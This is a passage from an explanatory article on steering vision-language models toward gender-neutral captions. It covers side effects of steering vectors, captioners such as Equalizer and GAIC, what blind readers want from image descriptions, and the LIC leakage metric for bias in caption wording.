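The vector is a difference between two averages, so it also steers captions toward whatever else is more common in the neutral group, such as children, distant figures or skiing.

The earlier two-dimensional example shows how this can change a detail. The first number measures how strongly the model leans toward a gendered word, and the second measures how prominent the human figure is. The steering vector is (−3, −0.2), and the photograph's activation is (2, 1). This time the vocabulary also includes "jacket" and "trees". "Jacket" has the output vector (0.1, 1), so it depends mostly on how prominent the figure is. "Trees" has (−0.4, 0.5), so it becomes more likely as the model leans away from gendered words. For simplicity, the model chooses both the noun and the detail from the same activation.

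| Strength α | Edited activation | "man" | "person" | "jacket" | "trees" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1) | 2.2 | −1.8 | 1.2 | −0.3 |
| 0.8 | (−0.4, 0.84) | −0.23 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| 1 | (−1, 0.8) | −0.84 | 1.16 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

At full steering strength, the score for "jacket" falls from 1.2 to 0.7 and the score for "trees" rises from −0.3 to 0.8. A caption with room for one detail would therefore mention the trees instead of the jacket, although the photograph is the same and the steering was meant to change only "man".

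Most of this shift happens because "trees" itself leans toward the neutral side in this invented model, and little of it comes from the accidental difference in prominence. Even with a perfectly clean vector of (−3, 0), "jacket" and "trees" would tie at 0.9. Better examples can thus remove side effects that arise because the vector contains something besides gender, but not those that arise because the model may also use the gender direction for other words.

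In a real model, starting with "a skier" instead of "a man" may also change later details without any further influence from the vector. The published captions suggest that the new noun isn't the only cause. Both steered versions of the skiing caption begin with "a skier", but the coarse one keeps the red jacket and the fine-grained one doesn't. If the model always picks the most likely word, that difference must come from the edits to the activations, because the noun is the same in both captions.

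### Side effects in language models

Researchers have studied side effects much more thoroughly in text-only models. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) is an early example that deals with social bias. Anthropic picked 29 features related to social bias and political views from a sparse autoencoder it had trained on its model Claude 3 Sonnet, and turned each one up and down. It measured bias with BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions that test whether a model relies on stereotypes about social groups.

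One feature was active in texts that discuss gender bias. Raising it from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10 percent and the age bias score by 13 percent. So the feature's label predicted neither the direction of its effect nor the kind of bias it would affect most. Similarly, a feature for opposition to abortion changed the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, while a feature about immigration changed it by only 3.9. A feature for neutrality and one for multiple perspectives had an unexpected benefit, reducing all nine kinds of bias that BBQ measures.

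*SteeringSafety* (2025) uses the term entanglement for when changing one behaviour unintentionally changes others. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) attributes this to behaviours sharing directions inside the model, so that an intervention meant for one also affects the others.

Steering one behaviour often changes others. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) tested three language models on 67 behaviours, such as being concise or refusing harmful requests. They computed each vector as a difference between averages, as in coarse steering, and used only strengths at which the text stayed intact. Another language model scored every response from 1 to 4 on each behaviour. Between 33 and 50 percent of the tested pairs of a steered behaviour and another behaviour showed a side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each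 steered behaviour. The typical side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. Random vectors changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, so the side effects don't come from just any disturbance.

Most of the variation was in how elaborate or terse the responses were. This is worth checking in captions too, because the tennis caption shrank from 20 words to 10 under coarse steering but kept the word "woman". A gender test that also reported average caption length would show whether the vector shortens captions.

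Comparing the directions of two steering vectors, such as one for gender and one for age, is a weak way to predict side effects. Ong and colleagues found that such similarity explained at most 23 percent of the variation in side effects. Side effects often depend on which of the two vectors is used for steering, and a similarity score can't capture this because it is the same either way. In one model, steering toward thoroughness made answers express uncertainty more often, while steering toward expressing uncertainty made them less thorough. Their own method, which traces how a vector's effect spreads through the layers, correctly predicted whether a major side effect would be an increase or a decrease in 68 to 78 percent of cases. That could help people decide what to check first, but they would still need to measure the side effects.

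Steering may have worse side effects in fine-tuned models. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* compares steering against social bias in pretrained and fine-tuned language models. Steering suppressed stereotypical outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in the fine-tuned ones. The vision-language models in the gender test have all been fine-tuned, so the second result is more relevant to them, although it comes from work on text.

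Steering vectors also work unevenly across inputs. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and Lynch (2024) found that accidental features of an input can substantially affect how well steering works on it. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) report that vectors with a positive effect on average often had the opposite effect on individual examples. For captions, this would mean that steering changes "person" to "man" for some photographs, and a conversion count would not include these changes.

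### Weaker steering

Lowering the steering strength is the simplest way to reduce side effects, but it doesn't always prevent them. Anthropic found that for all 29 features, the model did about as well as before on general knowledge questions when the strength was roughly between −5 and 5. Age bias still rose within that range.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods on two language models and found that side effects generally grow with the intended effect. Very weak steering sometimes improved unrelated scores. Reversing the vector removed or reversed those gains, which suggests that the gains also came from entanglement.

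In the two-dimensional example, any strength between about 0.67 and 0.94, such as 0.8, makes "person" score higher than "man" while "jacket" still scores higher than "trees". For the photograph with the activation (3.5, 1), where the model favors "man" more strongly, the range is about 1.17 to 1.41, so no single strength replaces the noun and keeps the jacket in both captions. Real photographs will vary at least as much, so a strength low enough to protect every detail will probably leave many gendered words in place. Sun and colleagues faced a similar trade-off with GGSS.

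### Cleaner example pairs

Example pairs that differ only in gender wording should reduce the side effects caused by the choice of examples, but nobody has tested them on neutral captions.

Braun and colleagues tested steering in text-only models, using examples written in seven formats. The resulting vectors often pointed in different directions, but no format clearly worked better than the others. In a later thesis, Braun reports that the formats also tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets, 36 of which covered a model's personality and conduct as an assistant. The behaviour being steered seems to matter more than the format of the examples. Steering worked better when the activation differences within the example pairs all pointed in a similar direction. Researchers could check this for gender before steering by comparing the change in activations from "man" to "person" across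 a few hundred captions.

Even a pair that differs in a single word may not isolate gender. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models*, Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff (2026) studied models that rank documents for a search query, using male, female and neutral versions of otherwise identical documents. The parts of the model that passed on the gender signal also passed on whether the document's words matched the query. They warn that a vector computed from such pairs could change how the model matches words as well as how it treats gender. This is the cause that remained in the example when the vector was (−3, 0).

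*Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* (2026) criticises steering vectors computed by comparing an image with a randomly disturbed copy. The disturbance changes the model's general writing style as well as its tendency to hallucinate, so the vector captures both. Its method, MESA, instead learns a small change to the image tokens that triggers hallucination while affecting little else. A gender version would have to learn a change that affects "man" but not "jacket", so somebody would have to specify what should stay the same.

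### Sparse features

Another approach is to find a representation in which gender is easier to separate from the rest of the content. Guimard, Bartsch and colleagues (2026), in *SEM*, measured how well a sparse autoencoder does this. They used CLIP's vectors for short texts such as "A photo of a female doctor", covering 100 professions with equal numbers of male and female versions.

They first trained a simple classifier to recognise the profession. Then they gave a second classifier only the profession scores from the first and asked it to guess the gender. If profession and gender were fully separate, it could do no better than chance, which is 50 percent. Their score is

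$$D = 1 - \frac{\text{acc}_{\text{scores}} - \text{acc}_{\text{chance}}}{\text{acc}_{\text{direct}} - \text{acc}_{\text{chance}}}$$

where $\text{acc}_{\text{scores}}$ is the second classifier's accuracy and $\text{acc}_{\text{direct}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier that sees the full representation. A score of 1 means complete separation and 0 means none.

According to the supplement to *SEM*, the second classifier predicted gender with 92.3 percent accuracy from the smaller CLIP model's ordinary vectors and 80.0 percent from the sparse features. Using the sparse features therefore raises $D$ from about 0.15 to 0.40. With the larger CLIP model, accuracy fell from 85.2 to 74.8 percent. Sparse features reduce entanglement considerably, but much of it remains.

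Guimard and colleagues then edited the features, strengthening those that matter for the profession and weakening those specific to one gender, and converted the result back into an ordinary vector. To measure how well this method and projection removal each preserved the profession, they took the cosine similarity between the edited vector for "female doctor" or "male doctor" and the original vector for "doctor". It was 0.878 with sparse features and 0.415 with projection removal. The similarity between the male and female vectors was 0.956 before editing. It rose to 0.974 with sparse features but fell to 0.916 with projection removal.

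The gap between 0.878 and 0.415 may make projection removal look more damaging than it is, because the reference vector for "doctor" is unedited. That vector has its own gender component, and in CLIP the vectors for neutral profession terms lie close to the male ones. Removing the gender component from a vector lowers its similarity to the reference even if everything else about doctors is preserved. But this can't explain why the male and female versions moved apart.

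None of this involves writing captions, and the results for text generation are weaker. Anthropic's features also came from a sparse autoencoder, but steering with them still had side effects. In tests by Yang, Jiang and colleagues, methods using sparse features or differences between averages generally had more side effects for the same amount of steering than methods that learn the vector by training.

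### Steering fewer tokens

The remaining option is to leave most of the caption unsteered. Anthropic steered both the user's question and the model's response. It suggested that steering only the response might be cleaner, but didn't test this.

There is some evidence for such restraint in vision-language models. *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (2026) describes BRACS, which steers a model toward the image but limits the steering where the model already attends to it enough. In one example, the unsteered caption described a yellow bus in a parking lot with two cars. Constant steering added a picture of a pink cup, two potted plants and a traffic light. BRACS described the bus and a colourful advertisement with people on it, without the spurious objects. On yes-or-no questions about which objects an image contains,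 constant steering changed a correct "yes" to "no" in 28 cases that BRACS left correct. Limiting the steering can therefore prevent false objects when the aim is to reduce hallucination, but it hasn't been tested with a gender vector.

Adjusting the strength for each token can still make responses less relevant and less fluent. Yang, Jiang and colleagues tested two versions of such a method and scored each response from 0 to 2 for the intended concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. On the smaller model, the version that steers all layers raised the concept score by 1.31 and lowered relevance by 0.48 and fluency by 0.07. The version that steers a single layer raised the concept score by 0.78 and lowered relevance by 0.59 and fluency by 0.38. Steering with a plain difference between averages raised the concept score by only 0.31 and lowered relevance by 0.27 and fluency by 0.26.

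Khayatan and colleagues describe their fine-grained steering as selective too, but in the published captions it dropped more details than coarse steering did. One likely reason is that an edit also affects the words after its target. If the program changes the activation at "a" so that "skier" comes next, the changed activation remains, and later layers use it again when the model generates the rest of the sentence.

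A simple test would be to let the steered model write "a skier", discard the edited activations, then run the unsteered model on the same two words and let it finish the caption. If the red jacket came back, the edit had removed it. If the trees stayed, they would be what the model normally writes after "a skier", and improving the vector would not remove them.

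## When does a neutral word make a caption less accurate or less useful?

Dropping the red jacket made the skier's caption less informative but not false. If the model correctly wrote "a man", changing it to "a person" may likewise remove something the reader needed, but it can't introduce an error, because "a person" is true of every man and every woman. If "a man" was wrong, the change corrects the caption.

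Some other neutral words can make a caption false. People often call adult women "girls", so changing "a girl serving drinks at a bar" to "a child serving drinks at a bar" probably makes the caption wrong. "Skier" is wrong if the person is on a snowboard.

### Four photographs

The captions in these four cases are invented. In the first photograph, a tiny figure stands on a distant ridge, and the model writes "a man standing on a ridge". The gender is a guess, and "a person" would leave out nothing the photograph shows. Models also tend to guess male. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026) tested four models on more than 800 images that hide the person's gender, such as workers in full gear or figures seen from behind. With slight pressure from the prompt, the models defaulted to male, even for occupations that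 people strongly associate with women. The activations for the image often leaned toward "female" while the model answered "male". But that leaning presumably comes from the occupation, so it's no better as evidence of the person's gender, and steering the model to express it would only replace one stereotype with another.

The second photograph, which appeared earlier, shows a woman repairing a car, with her face in plain view. The caption "A person repairing a car" is true, and readers of a repair manual wouldn't need to know her gender. But in an article about women entering the trade, the editor chose the picture because the mechanic is a woman, and a blind reader who hears "a person" won't know why it is there. The right caption depends on the surrounding text, which the model doesn't have unless someone includes it in the prompt.

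In the third case, the publisher knows the subject's name. *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (Hanley, Barocas and colleagues, 2021) compares how Facebook and two American museums describe people in alt text, the written descriptions that screen readers read aloud to blind users. One of the museums, Cooper Hewitt in New York, tells its staff to name recognizable people and also describe how they look. Knowing a person's name can provide facts that aren't in the photograph, such as their publicly stated gender. It is false to call a publicly non-binary person "a woman", however confident the model is. "A person" is true of someone who is publicly a woman, but it leaves out a publicly known fact.

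The fourth photograph shows two people, and the caption reads "a woman handing a man a key". After steering, it might read "a person handing a person a key". The new caption is still true, but if the next sentence begins "The man is smiling", the reader can no longer tell which person is meant. A writer can avoid this problem by using other details, as in Cooper Hewitt's example, which distinguishes a person on the left in a halter top from a person on the right with long hair. Steering may remove those details too, since fine-grained steering removed mentions of clothing from all three captions in the supplement of Khayatan and colleagues.

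### Wording that depends on the evidence

Many captioning researchers think a model should name a person's gender when the photograph shows it clearly and use a neutral word otherwise. A small calculation shows what "clearly" could mean. Suppose a correct gendered word is worth $b$ to the reader, a wrong one does harm $c$, and "person" does neither. If the model is right with probability $p$, naming the gender is worthwhile when

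$$p\,b > (1-p)\,c, \qquad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{c}{b+c}$$

If a wrong word does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the model should be at least 80 percent sure before using the word. If the harm is 49 times as great as the good, the threshold is 98 percent. According to Hanley and colleagues, Facebook's automatic descriptions used thresholds of about 80 percent for ordinary concepts and up to 98 percent for a few sensitive ones. Facebook left gender out however confident the model was.

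An early attempt to train a captioner this way is Equalizer, which Hendricks and colleagues introduced in 2018. They took an existing captioning model and trained it further on COCO with two extra penalties. For the first, they cover the person in the photograph with a patch of average colour and penalise the model for preferring either gender:

$$C = |\,p(\text{woman}) - p(\text{man})\,|$$

The second penalty uses the uncovered photograph. If the human caption says "woman", it is

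$$F = \frac{p(\text{man})}{p(\text{woman}) + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the human caption says "man", the two words change places.

Neither penalty includes the probability of "person". If the model gives "woman" 0.5, "man" 0.2 and "person" 0.3, then $F$ is 0.4. If it gives them 0.1, 0.04 and 0.86, $F$ is still 0.4, but the model now writes "person". Hendricks and colleagues left "person" out so that the model could stay neutral when unsure. But the penalties also allow "person" for a clear portrait, and only the ordinary training on human captions discourages it.

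*Mitigating Gender Bias in Captioning Systems* (Tang, Du and colleagues, 2021) trains a model, GAIC (Guided Attention Image Captioning), to produce the neutral word directly. The model first captions the photograph, and the program records which regions the model used for the gendered word. The program then blanks out those regions and trains the model to caption what is left, with "person" or "child" in place of the gendered word. If the model had inferred "man" from a laptop, the laptop is now missing, so the model has trouble producing the rest of the caption and is penalized. It therefore learns to base the gendered word on the person instead. A variant also uses outlines of the people in 10 percent of the training images.

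The next table shows how often each model named the gender correctly, named it wrongly or used no gendered word. The Equalizer test has about three photographs of men for each photograph of a woman. The GAIC test has 500 of each, which Tang and colleagues selected so that objects such as skateboards appear about equally often with women and with men.

| Model | Women: correct | Women: wrong | Women: neutral | Men: correct | Men: wrong | Men: neutral |
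|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline for Equalizer | 46.3% | 34.1% | 19.6% | 75.1% | 4.2% | 20.7% |
| Equalizer | 57.4% | 13.0% | 29.6% | 59.0% | 4.6% | 36.4% |
| Baseline for GAIC | 53.2% | 25.1% | 22.7% | 62.7% | 4.4% | 32.9% |
| GAIC | 62.0% | 16.9% | 21.1% | 77.3% | 4.2% | 18.5% |
| GAIC with outlines | 64.1% | 13.1% | 22.8% | 75.3% | 4.0% | 20.7% |

Equalizer lowered the overall error rate from 12.8 to 7.0 percent, and from 19.3 to 8.1 percent on a set with equal numbers of women and men. Almost all of the improvement was in photographs of women, where wrong words became either correct or neutral. In photographs of men, the additional neutral words replaced correct ones, and the error rate didn't fall.

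Some of those men were clearly visible. In a shorter workshop version of the article, Hendricks and colleagues looked only at photographs where at least four of the five human captions mention gender. Equalizer used a neutral word for 18.5 percent of the men, compared with 8.1 percent for the baseline. It also wasn't neutral enough when the researchers covered the people in the test photographs. It still wrote male words about twice as often as female ones, although this was the most even ratio of the models they compared.

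GAIC reduced errors for women without using more neutral words, and for men it used far fewer than its baseline did. Better attention to the person can therefore improve accuracy without making captions less specific. But both tests use only photographs where at least one human caption names a gender, so they are little help in judging captions of people whose gender nobody could tell. Some labels are also doubtful. When Tang and colleagues had people check a sample, 92 percent of the "women" labels and 95 percent of the "men" labels were judged correct, and most of the wrong ones came from photographs where the evidence of gender was vague.

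Coarse steering doesn't make this distinction and gives every caption the same push. The result may still depend somewhat on the evidence, because a fixed push changes the word only where the model's preference for "man" is weak. In the two-dimensional example, the caption for the photograph where the model preferred "man" more strongly kept the word even at full steering strength. This would fit the selective view if strong preferences came only from clear evidence, but a snowboard or a kitchen can also produce a strong preference.

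Fine-grained steering converted 632 of the 794 gendered terms in LLaVA's captions to neutral ones, and most of those 632 must have described people whose gender was clear. In the labelled COCO photographs that Lin and colleagues use, gender is unclear in 3,410 and visible in 10,780, so it is unclear in about 24 percent. If LLaVA's gendered terms divide in the same way, about 190 of them describe people whose gender is unclear. Even if steering converted all 190, the other 440 or so conversions described people whose gender was visible. The number may be higher, because the model probably names gender less often when it is unclear, and because the sampling rule may have excluded some people whose gender is unclear.

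### What people want from a description

Some people would count those 440 conversions as improvements because they object to reading gender from appearance. In 2020, Google's image recognition service stopped returning the labels "man" and "woman" and returned "person" instead, on the grounds that appearance doesn't reveal a person's gender. Facebook gave a similar reason for leaving gender out. The objection applies to the probability $p$ in the calculation, because a captioner trained on COCO learns how likely a stranger is to write "woman", which may differ from how likely the person is to be a woman. Hendricks and colleagues acknowledge that nobody asked the people in the photographs their gender, so their error rates measure disagreement with the annotators.

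The opposing view is that blind readers should get the information that sighted people get. Cooper Hewitt's guidelines warn that caution about sensitive subjects tends to remove information. Hanley and colleagues give an extreme example from an art exhibition about Facebook's image descriptions, where a photograph of President Kennedy in his car just before his assassination had the accurate but nearly useless description "Ten people, car."

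Blind people have given researchers more specific reasons for wanting to know. For *It's Complicated*, Bennett, Gleason and colleagues (2021) interviewed 25 screen reader users. One, a Black man, had argued online with an activist who told him he was talking to her in a way typical of men. He hadn't known she was a woman. Nineteen participants said information about appearance was especially important when a conversation was about identity, and eleven said they often wondered what people looked like.

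Be My AI, an app that describes photographs to blind users, states people's apparent gender, age and ethnicity. *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025) reports that users appreciated this detail, although three of them had received descriptions with the wrong gender. One participant wanted more factual wording and suggested replacing "an older woman" with "a woman with grey hair", which removes the judgement about age but keeps the one about gender.

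Errors are particularly harmful to these readers because they can't check the description against the picture. Errors also hurt the people described. In interviews by Bennett and colleagues, nine of the eleven non-binary and transgender participants said that misrepresentation had affected them strongly. One, who is neither a man nor a woman, had tried the app Seeing AI on photographs of themself, and it described them once as a 35-year-old woman and once as a 50-year-old man.

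The participants always preferred the words a person uses for themself, and they accepted the gender on a social media profile as a source. When the describer knows nothing about the person, 24 of the 25 preferred visible details, such as hairstyle and clothing, to identity labels. But two thought this withheld information from blind people, because a sighted describer who assumes a gender should say so. A few of the non-binary and transgender participants wanted descriptions to recognize them by stating their gender correctly, rather than calling them "a person".

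Describing visible details doesn't avoid the problem entirely. Hanley and colleagues point out that each detail gets too much weight in a very short description. A reader who hears "person" and "red nail polish" will probably infer a woman, and may be wrong. Whoever selects the details also influences what readers infer. Facebook, for example, excluded "man" and "woman" but kept "beard" and "jewelry".

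The two museums combine these ideas. The Museum of Contemporary Art in Chicago uses "person" by default unless gender is "clearly evident and verifiable", while Cooper Hewitt also accepts gender that is "clearly performed". Curators can look up who is in a picture, but a captioner that receives only the photograph can't verify the person's gender. These were the policies in 2021, and the companies' rules in particular may have changed since.

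For a photograph of a stranger, "a person" plus a few visible details would satisfy most of these demands, but the steering would have to keep those details, which the published method doesn't reliably do. When a user asks an assistant whether the person at the door looks like a man or a woman, a neutral answer is unhelpful. The evidence doesn't establish which default most blind readers would want. Bennett and colleagues deliberately recruited people of colour and non-binary or transgender people, whom AI misidentifies more often, and even they disagreed. Six wanted companies to release AI descriptions of race, gender and disability, nine wanted them to wait for safeguards, and ten doubted that AI should describe these traits at all.

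### Does neutral wording hide women?

Another objection is that neutral words make women less visible. The best recent evidence comes from *Neutrality Bites* (Finkley, Li and Walsh, 2026), in which six language models continued a story about a talking animal whose gender the prompt didn't state. The 23,800 stories covered seven animals and four settings, and a program identified which pronouns referred to the animal. An earlier survey gave 1,327 people nearly the same task, using only the river setting.

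| Writer | Masculine | Feminine | Neutral pronoun or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six language models | 40.6% | 2.2% | 57.2% |
| People | 39.9% | 13.4% | 46.7% |

The models used masculine pronouns about as often as people did, so neutral wording seems to have replaced mainly female characters. Among characters with a gender, about 5 percent were female in the models' stories and 25 percent in the people's. GPT-5.1 had the highest share of male characters, at 65 percent. In UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026), Melanie Walsh, the study's senior author, suggests that companies use neutral wording to avoid bias in ambiguous contexts. This remains a hypothesis because outsiders can't inspect how most of these models were trained.

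The result may be relevant to captions, but a storyteller can choose a character's gender freely. Finkley and colleagues recommend distributing genders more evenly across characters, and a captioner that did this would often give real people the wrong gender. Neutral captions could still hide women in a similar way if steering converted "woman" more often than "man". The published conversion counts don't separate the two words.

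Equalizer's results suggest that neutral words needn't make women less visible in captions. Equalizer used neutral words for more women than its baseline did, but it also correctly called more women "woman". This is because it called far fewer women "man", an error that makes a woman less visible than the word "person" does.

The effect of a neutral caption also depends on whom readers imagine when they hear "a person". The people in the survey started from an animal without a gender and wrote "he" three times as often as "she". If readers of captions do the same, many will picture a man when they hear a neutral caption of a female mechanic. A study could test this by asking people to describe whom they imagine after hearing neutral captions.

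### Steering only when the input calls for it

Steering can be adapted to each photograph. For example, L2S (Learn to Steer), a small network from Parekh and colleagues, predicts a steering vector for each input. On questions about whether an object appears in a COCO photograph, applying the same average vector to every photograph lowered LLaVA's accuracy by 0.6 to 1.9 points, depending on the set of questions, while L2S raised it by 2.2 to 3.6 points.

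In descriptions of 500 COCO photographs, L2S lowered two measures of invented objects, one from 17.3 to 16.1 percent and the other from 52.8 to 51.8 percent. The descriptions also mentioned more of the objects that were present, up from 71.2 to 73.5 percent. These modest gains show that steering can reduce errors without making descriptions vaguer.

The safety results show more clearly why the vector should depend on the input. A fixed vector built only from refusals lowered the score for unsafe answers from 0.276 to 0.089, close to L2S's 0.082. But with the fixed vector, the model recommended an expert in only 28 percent of the cases that called for one, compared with 40 percent with L2S.

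To adapt L2S to gender, researchers would need training examples whose desired wording is "a person" for a hidden figure and "a woman" or "a man" for a clear portrait. The network would then have to learn both whether gender is visible and which direction to steer the caption.

*AMBISTEER* (Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026) separates those two jobs. It deals with ambiguous questions, such as "What is the man holding?" when the photograph shows several men. The model should then be cautious, either asking which man the user means or covering each of them, but it should answer a clear question directly. AmbiSteer uses one steering vector for the cautious behaviour and a simple classifier that predicts from the model's activations whether the question is ambiguous. The program adds the vector if the classifier predicts ambiguity and subtracts it otherwise. The prompt also includes an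 instruction to be cautious where appropriate.

Steering alone had little effect in tests of three models on two datasets. On one dataset, Qwen3-VL asked for clarification in 3 percent of ambiguous cases with steering alone, 44 percent with the prompt alone and 92 percent with both. Without the classifier, however, the combination also produced cautious answers to clear questions.

| Method (average over models and datasets) | Cautious when ambiguous | Cautious when clear | Handled appropriately |
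|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and steering | 86.4% | 66.3% | 59.0% |
| AmbiSteer | 73.6% | 17.0% | 77.0% |

The classifier was right in 77 percent of cases on one dataset, where its mistakes caused most of the remaining failures. It was right in 94 percent of cases on the other, where most of the remaining failures occurred because the model didn't respond as intended even when the classifier was right. In a manual check of 50 ambiguous questions per model, between 9 and 16 answers covered several possibilities as intended but contained factual errors.

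A gender version would classify photographs by whether gender is visible, and should probably leave clear portraits unsteered instead of subtracting the vector. Subtracting would push the caption toward the average gendered example, which in COCO is more often male, so a caption that called a woman "a person" might instead call her "a man".

The classifier would have to be very accurate, because photographs where gender is clear outnumber those where it is unclear. Suppose steering always works and the classifier is right 77 percent of the time on both kinds. In the COCO set with 3,410 unclear and 10,780 clear photographs, captions would become neutral for about 2,630 unclear photographs and 2,480 clear ones, so nearly half of the changes would remove gender that is visible in the photograph. At 94 percent accuracy, only about 650 clear photographs would get neutral captions. The gate in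 GGSS wouldn't solve this, since it steers most strongly where the demographic signal is strongest.

Neither L2S nor AmbiSteer was built for gendered captions, but BioPro was. Lin and colleagues compute its projection from 5,000 pairs of images, each with a man and a woman, and test it on captions from LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT. Their main score combines neutrality on unclear photographs with faithfulness on clear ones:

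$$CBR = \sqrt{BR_n^2 + (BR_e - BR_e^{base})^2}$$

$BR_n$ is the share of captions with gendered words for photographs where gender is unclear, $BR_e$ is the same share for photographs where gender is clear, and $BR_e^{base}$ is $BR_e$ before the intervention. Lower scores are better. A model that uses gendered words for 50 percent of unclear photographs and 90 percent of clear ones before steering scores 0.50. Steering that lowers both shares to 10 percent raises the score to 0.81, which is worse by this measure than not steering at all. A selective method that reaches 10 percent on unclear photographs and 85 percent on clear ones scores 0.11.

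The score counts any gendered word as faithful, so a captioner that called every clearly visible woman "a man" would lose no points. The score is therefore useful only alongside a gender error rate.

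## Can a caption without gendered words still be biased?

A gender error rate would cover what BioPro's score misses, but neither measure covers the rest of the caption. Suppose two photographs show somebody kneeling beside a bicycle in a garage, with tools on the floor, and differ only in the person's gender. A steered model could caption the man "a person fixing a bicycle in a garage" and the woman "a young person posing next to a bicycle". As with the two speakers at the lectern, the gendered words are gone but the gender → context bias remains, because only the man is described as working and the woman is described as young and posing.

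A caption without gendered words can still be biased in its verbs and adjectives. Hirota and colleagues report that "posing" goes with women more than 60 percent of the time in COCO's training captions, although COCO has about twice as many photographs of men. In the captions of OSCAR, an older captioning model, "little" went with women 91 percent of the time. Clothes and places can differ too: "suit" goes with men 82 percent of the time, and "kitchen" goes with women about twice as often as with men. Roles can also differ, if a model calls a man in scrubs "a doctor" and a woman in the same scrubs "a nurse". Roles matter especially after steering, because in the published examples it replaced "man" with "skier" and "woman" with "tennis player".

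The model doesn't always cause such differences. In an example from Lin and colleagues, BioPro changes "a young man" to "a person" but keeps the blue shirt, the red hat and the skateboard. Skateboards appear with men more than 90 percent of the time in COCO, so anyone who knows the dataset would guess that the person is a man. The caption is still accurate, and removing the skateboard would make it worse. A test for bias in the remaining words therefore needs something to compare them with.

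### The leakage test

Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2022), in *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning*, compared model captions with human ones. If captions describe men and women alike, nobody should be able to work out a person's gender once the gendered words are gone. Their test has four steps:

1. Collect a model's captions for COCO photographs with gender labels, half of men and half of women.
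2. Replace every gendered word with the same marker.
3. Train a classifier to guess the gender from the remaining words, and test it on captions it hasn't seen.
4. Do the same with human captions, after blanking out any word the model never uses. People have a larger vocabulary, which would otherwise distort the comparison.

The resulting score is called LIC (Leakage for Image Captioning). It counts correct guesses, weighted by the classifier's confidence:

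$$\text{LIC}_M = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\, c_i, \qquad \text{LIC} = \text{LIC}_M - \text{LIC}_D$$

Here $s_i$ is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct gender for caption $i$, and $c_i$ is 1 if its prediction is correct and 0 otherwise. $\text{LIC}_D$ is the same average for the human captions. Published scores are multiplied by 100. A classifier with no information about gender is right half the time with a confidence of one half, which gives a score of 25.

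A small invented example has four photographs. The number after each guess is the classifier's confidence in it.

| Person | Model caption | Guess | $s_i c_i$ | Human caption | Guess | $s_i c_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| woman | a ___ posing with a bicycle | woman, 0.9 | 0.9 | a ___ next to a bicycle | woman, 0.7 | 0.7 |
| man | a ___ fixing a bicycle | man, 0.8 | 0.8 | a ___ kneeling by a bicycle | man, 0.6 | 0.6 |
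| woman | a ___ holding a small dog | woman, 0.6 | 0.6 | a ___ and a dog on a couch | man, 0.6 | 0 |
| man | a ___ standing in a kitchen | woman, 0.7 | 0 | a ___ making coffee | man, 0.6 | 0.6 |

The model's captions score 2.3 / 4 = 0.575 and the human captions score 1.9 / 4 = 0.475. LIC is the difference, 0.10, usually reported as 10, so the model's captions reveal more about gender than the human ones do.

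All nine captioning models in the 2022 test had a positive LIC, from 3.7 to 11.8. The human captions were already far from neutral, scoring about 39 when chance is 25. OSCAR's captions scored 48.5, which is 23.5 points above chance. The human captions account for 14.3 of those points, and the model added the other 9.2. A model with a LIC of zero would therefore still describe men and women as differently as COCO's workers did.

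Part of that human baseline comes from the photographs, which show more men on skateboards, and part may come from workers who describe similar scenes differently. LIC doesn't separate the two. More accurate models also tended to have a higher LIC, although the relationship was weak. That makes sense, because a caption that correctly mentions a tie or a surfboard gives the classifier more evidence about the person's gender.

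The LIC score also depends on the classifier. The captioner NIC scored 3.7 with a small network trained from scratch and −0.8 with a fine-tuned version of BERT, a pretrained language model. NIC had the lowest score with both classifiers, but with BERT it no longer seemed to amplify bias.

Steering edits the language model, so it matters how much of the bias comes from there. Hirota and colleagues covered both the person and the object most strongly linked to gender in each photograph, then had OSCAR caption what was left. OSCAR's score fell from 48.5 to 39.0, which is still 14 points above chance. They conclude that the language model produces a large part of the bias. They may be right, but some of the remaining bias could come from the image, because the rest of the scene was still visible and a covered figure can leave clues such as its outline.

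### When fixing one bias increases another

Equalizer, the captioner that Hendricks and colleagues had trained to get gender right, had the highest LIC in the 2022 test. It again made fewer gender errors than its baseline, but its LIC was 11.8, compared with the baseline's 7.2. Once the model has generated a gendered word, it seems to produce more words that fit the stereotype. The baseline captioned one photograph "a man and a baby elephant". Equalizer corrected the gender but produced "a woman in a bikini standing next to a dog".

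Hirota and colleagues responded in 2023 with LIBRA, a model that rewrites another model's finished captions. To train it, they added bias to human-written captions. Where a caption's other words suggested the opposite gender, they sometimes swapped the gendered word to match. In other captions, they had a language model replace some of the non-gendered words and kept the versions that made the person's gender easier to guess. LIBRA learned to recover the original caption from the biased one and the photograph.

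| Captioner | Wrong gender | LIC |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 14.6% | 1.4 |
| With Equalizer | 7.8% | 6.8 |
| With LIBRA | 5.1% | 0.4 |

LIBRA improved both scores here, but with OSCAR, a stronger captioner, it made the opposite trade-off, lowering LIC from 2.4 to 0.3 and raising gender errors from 3.0 to 4.6 percent. Hirota and colleagues found that many of the new errors were in photographs with too little evidence of gender, where OSCAR alone had perhaps guessed correctly from context, such as a skateboard.

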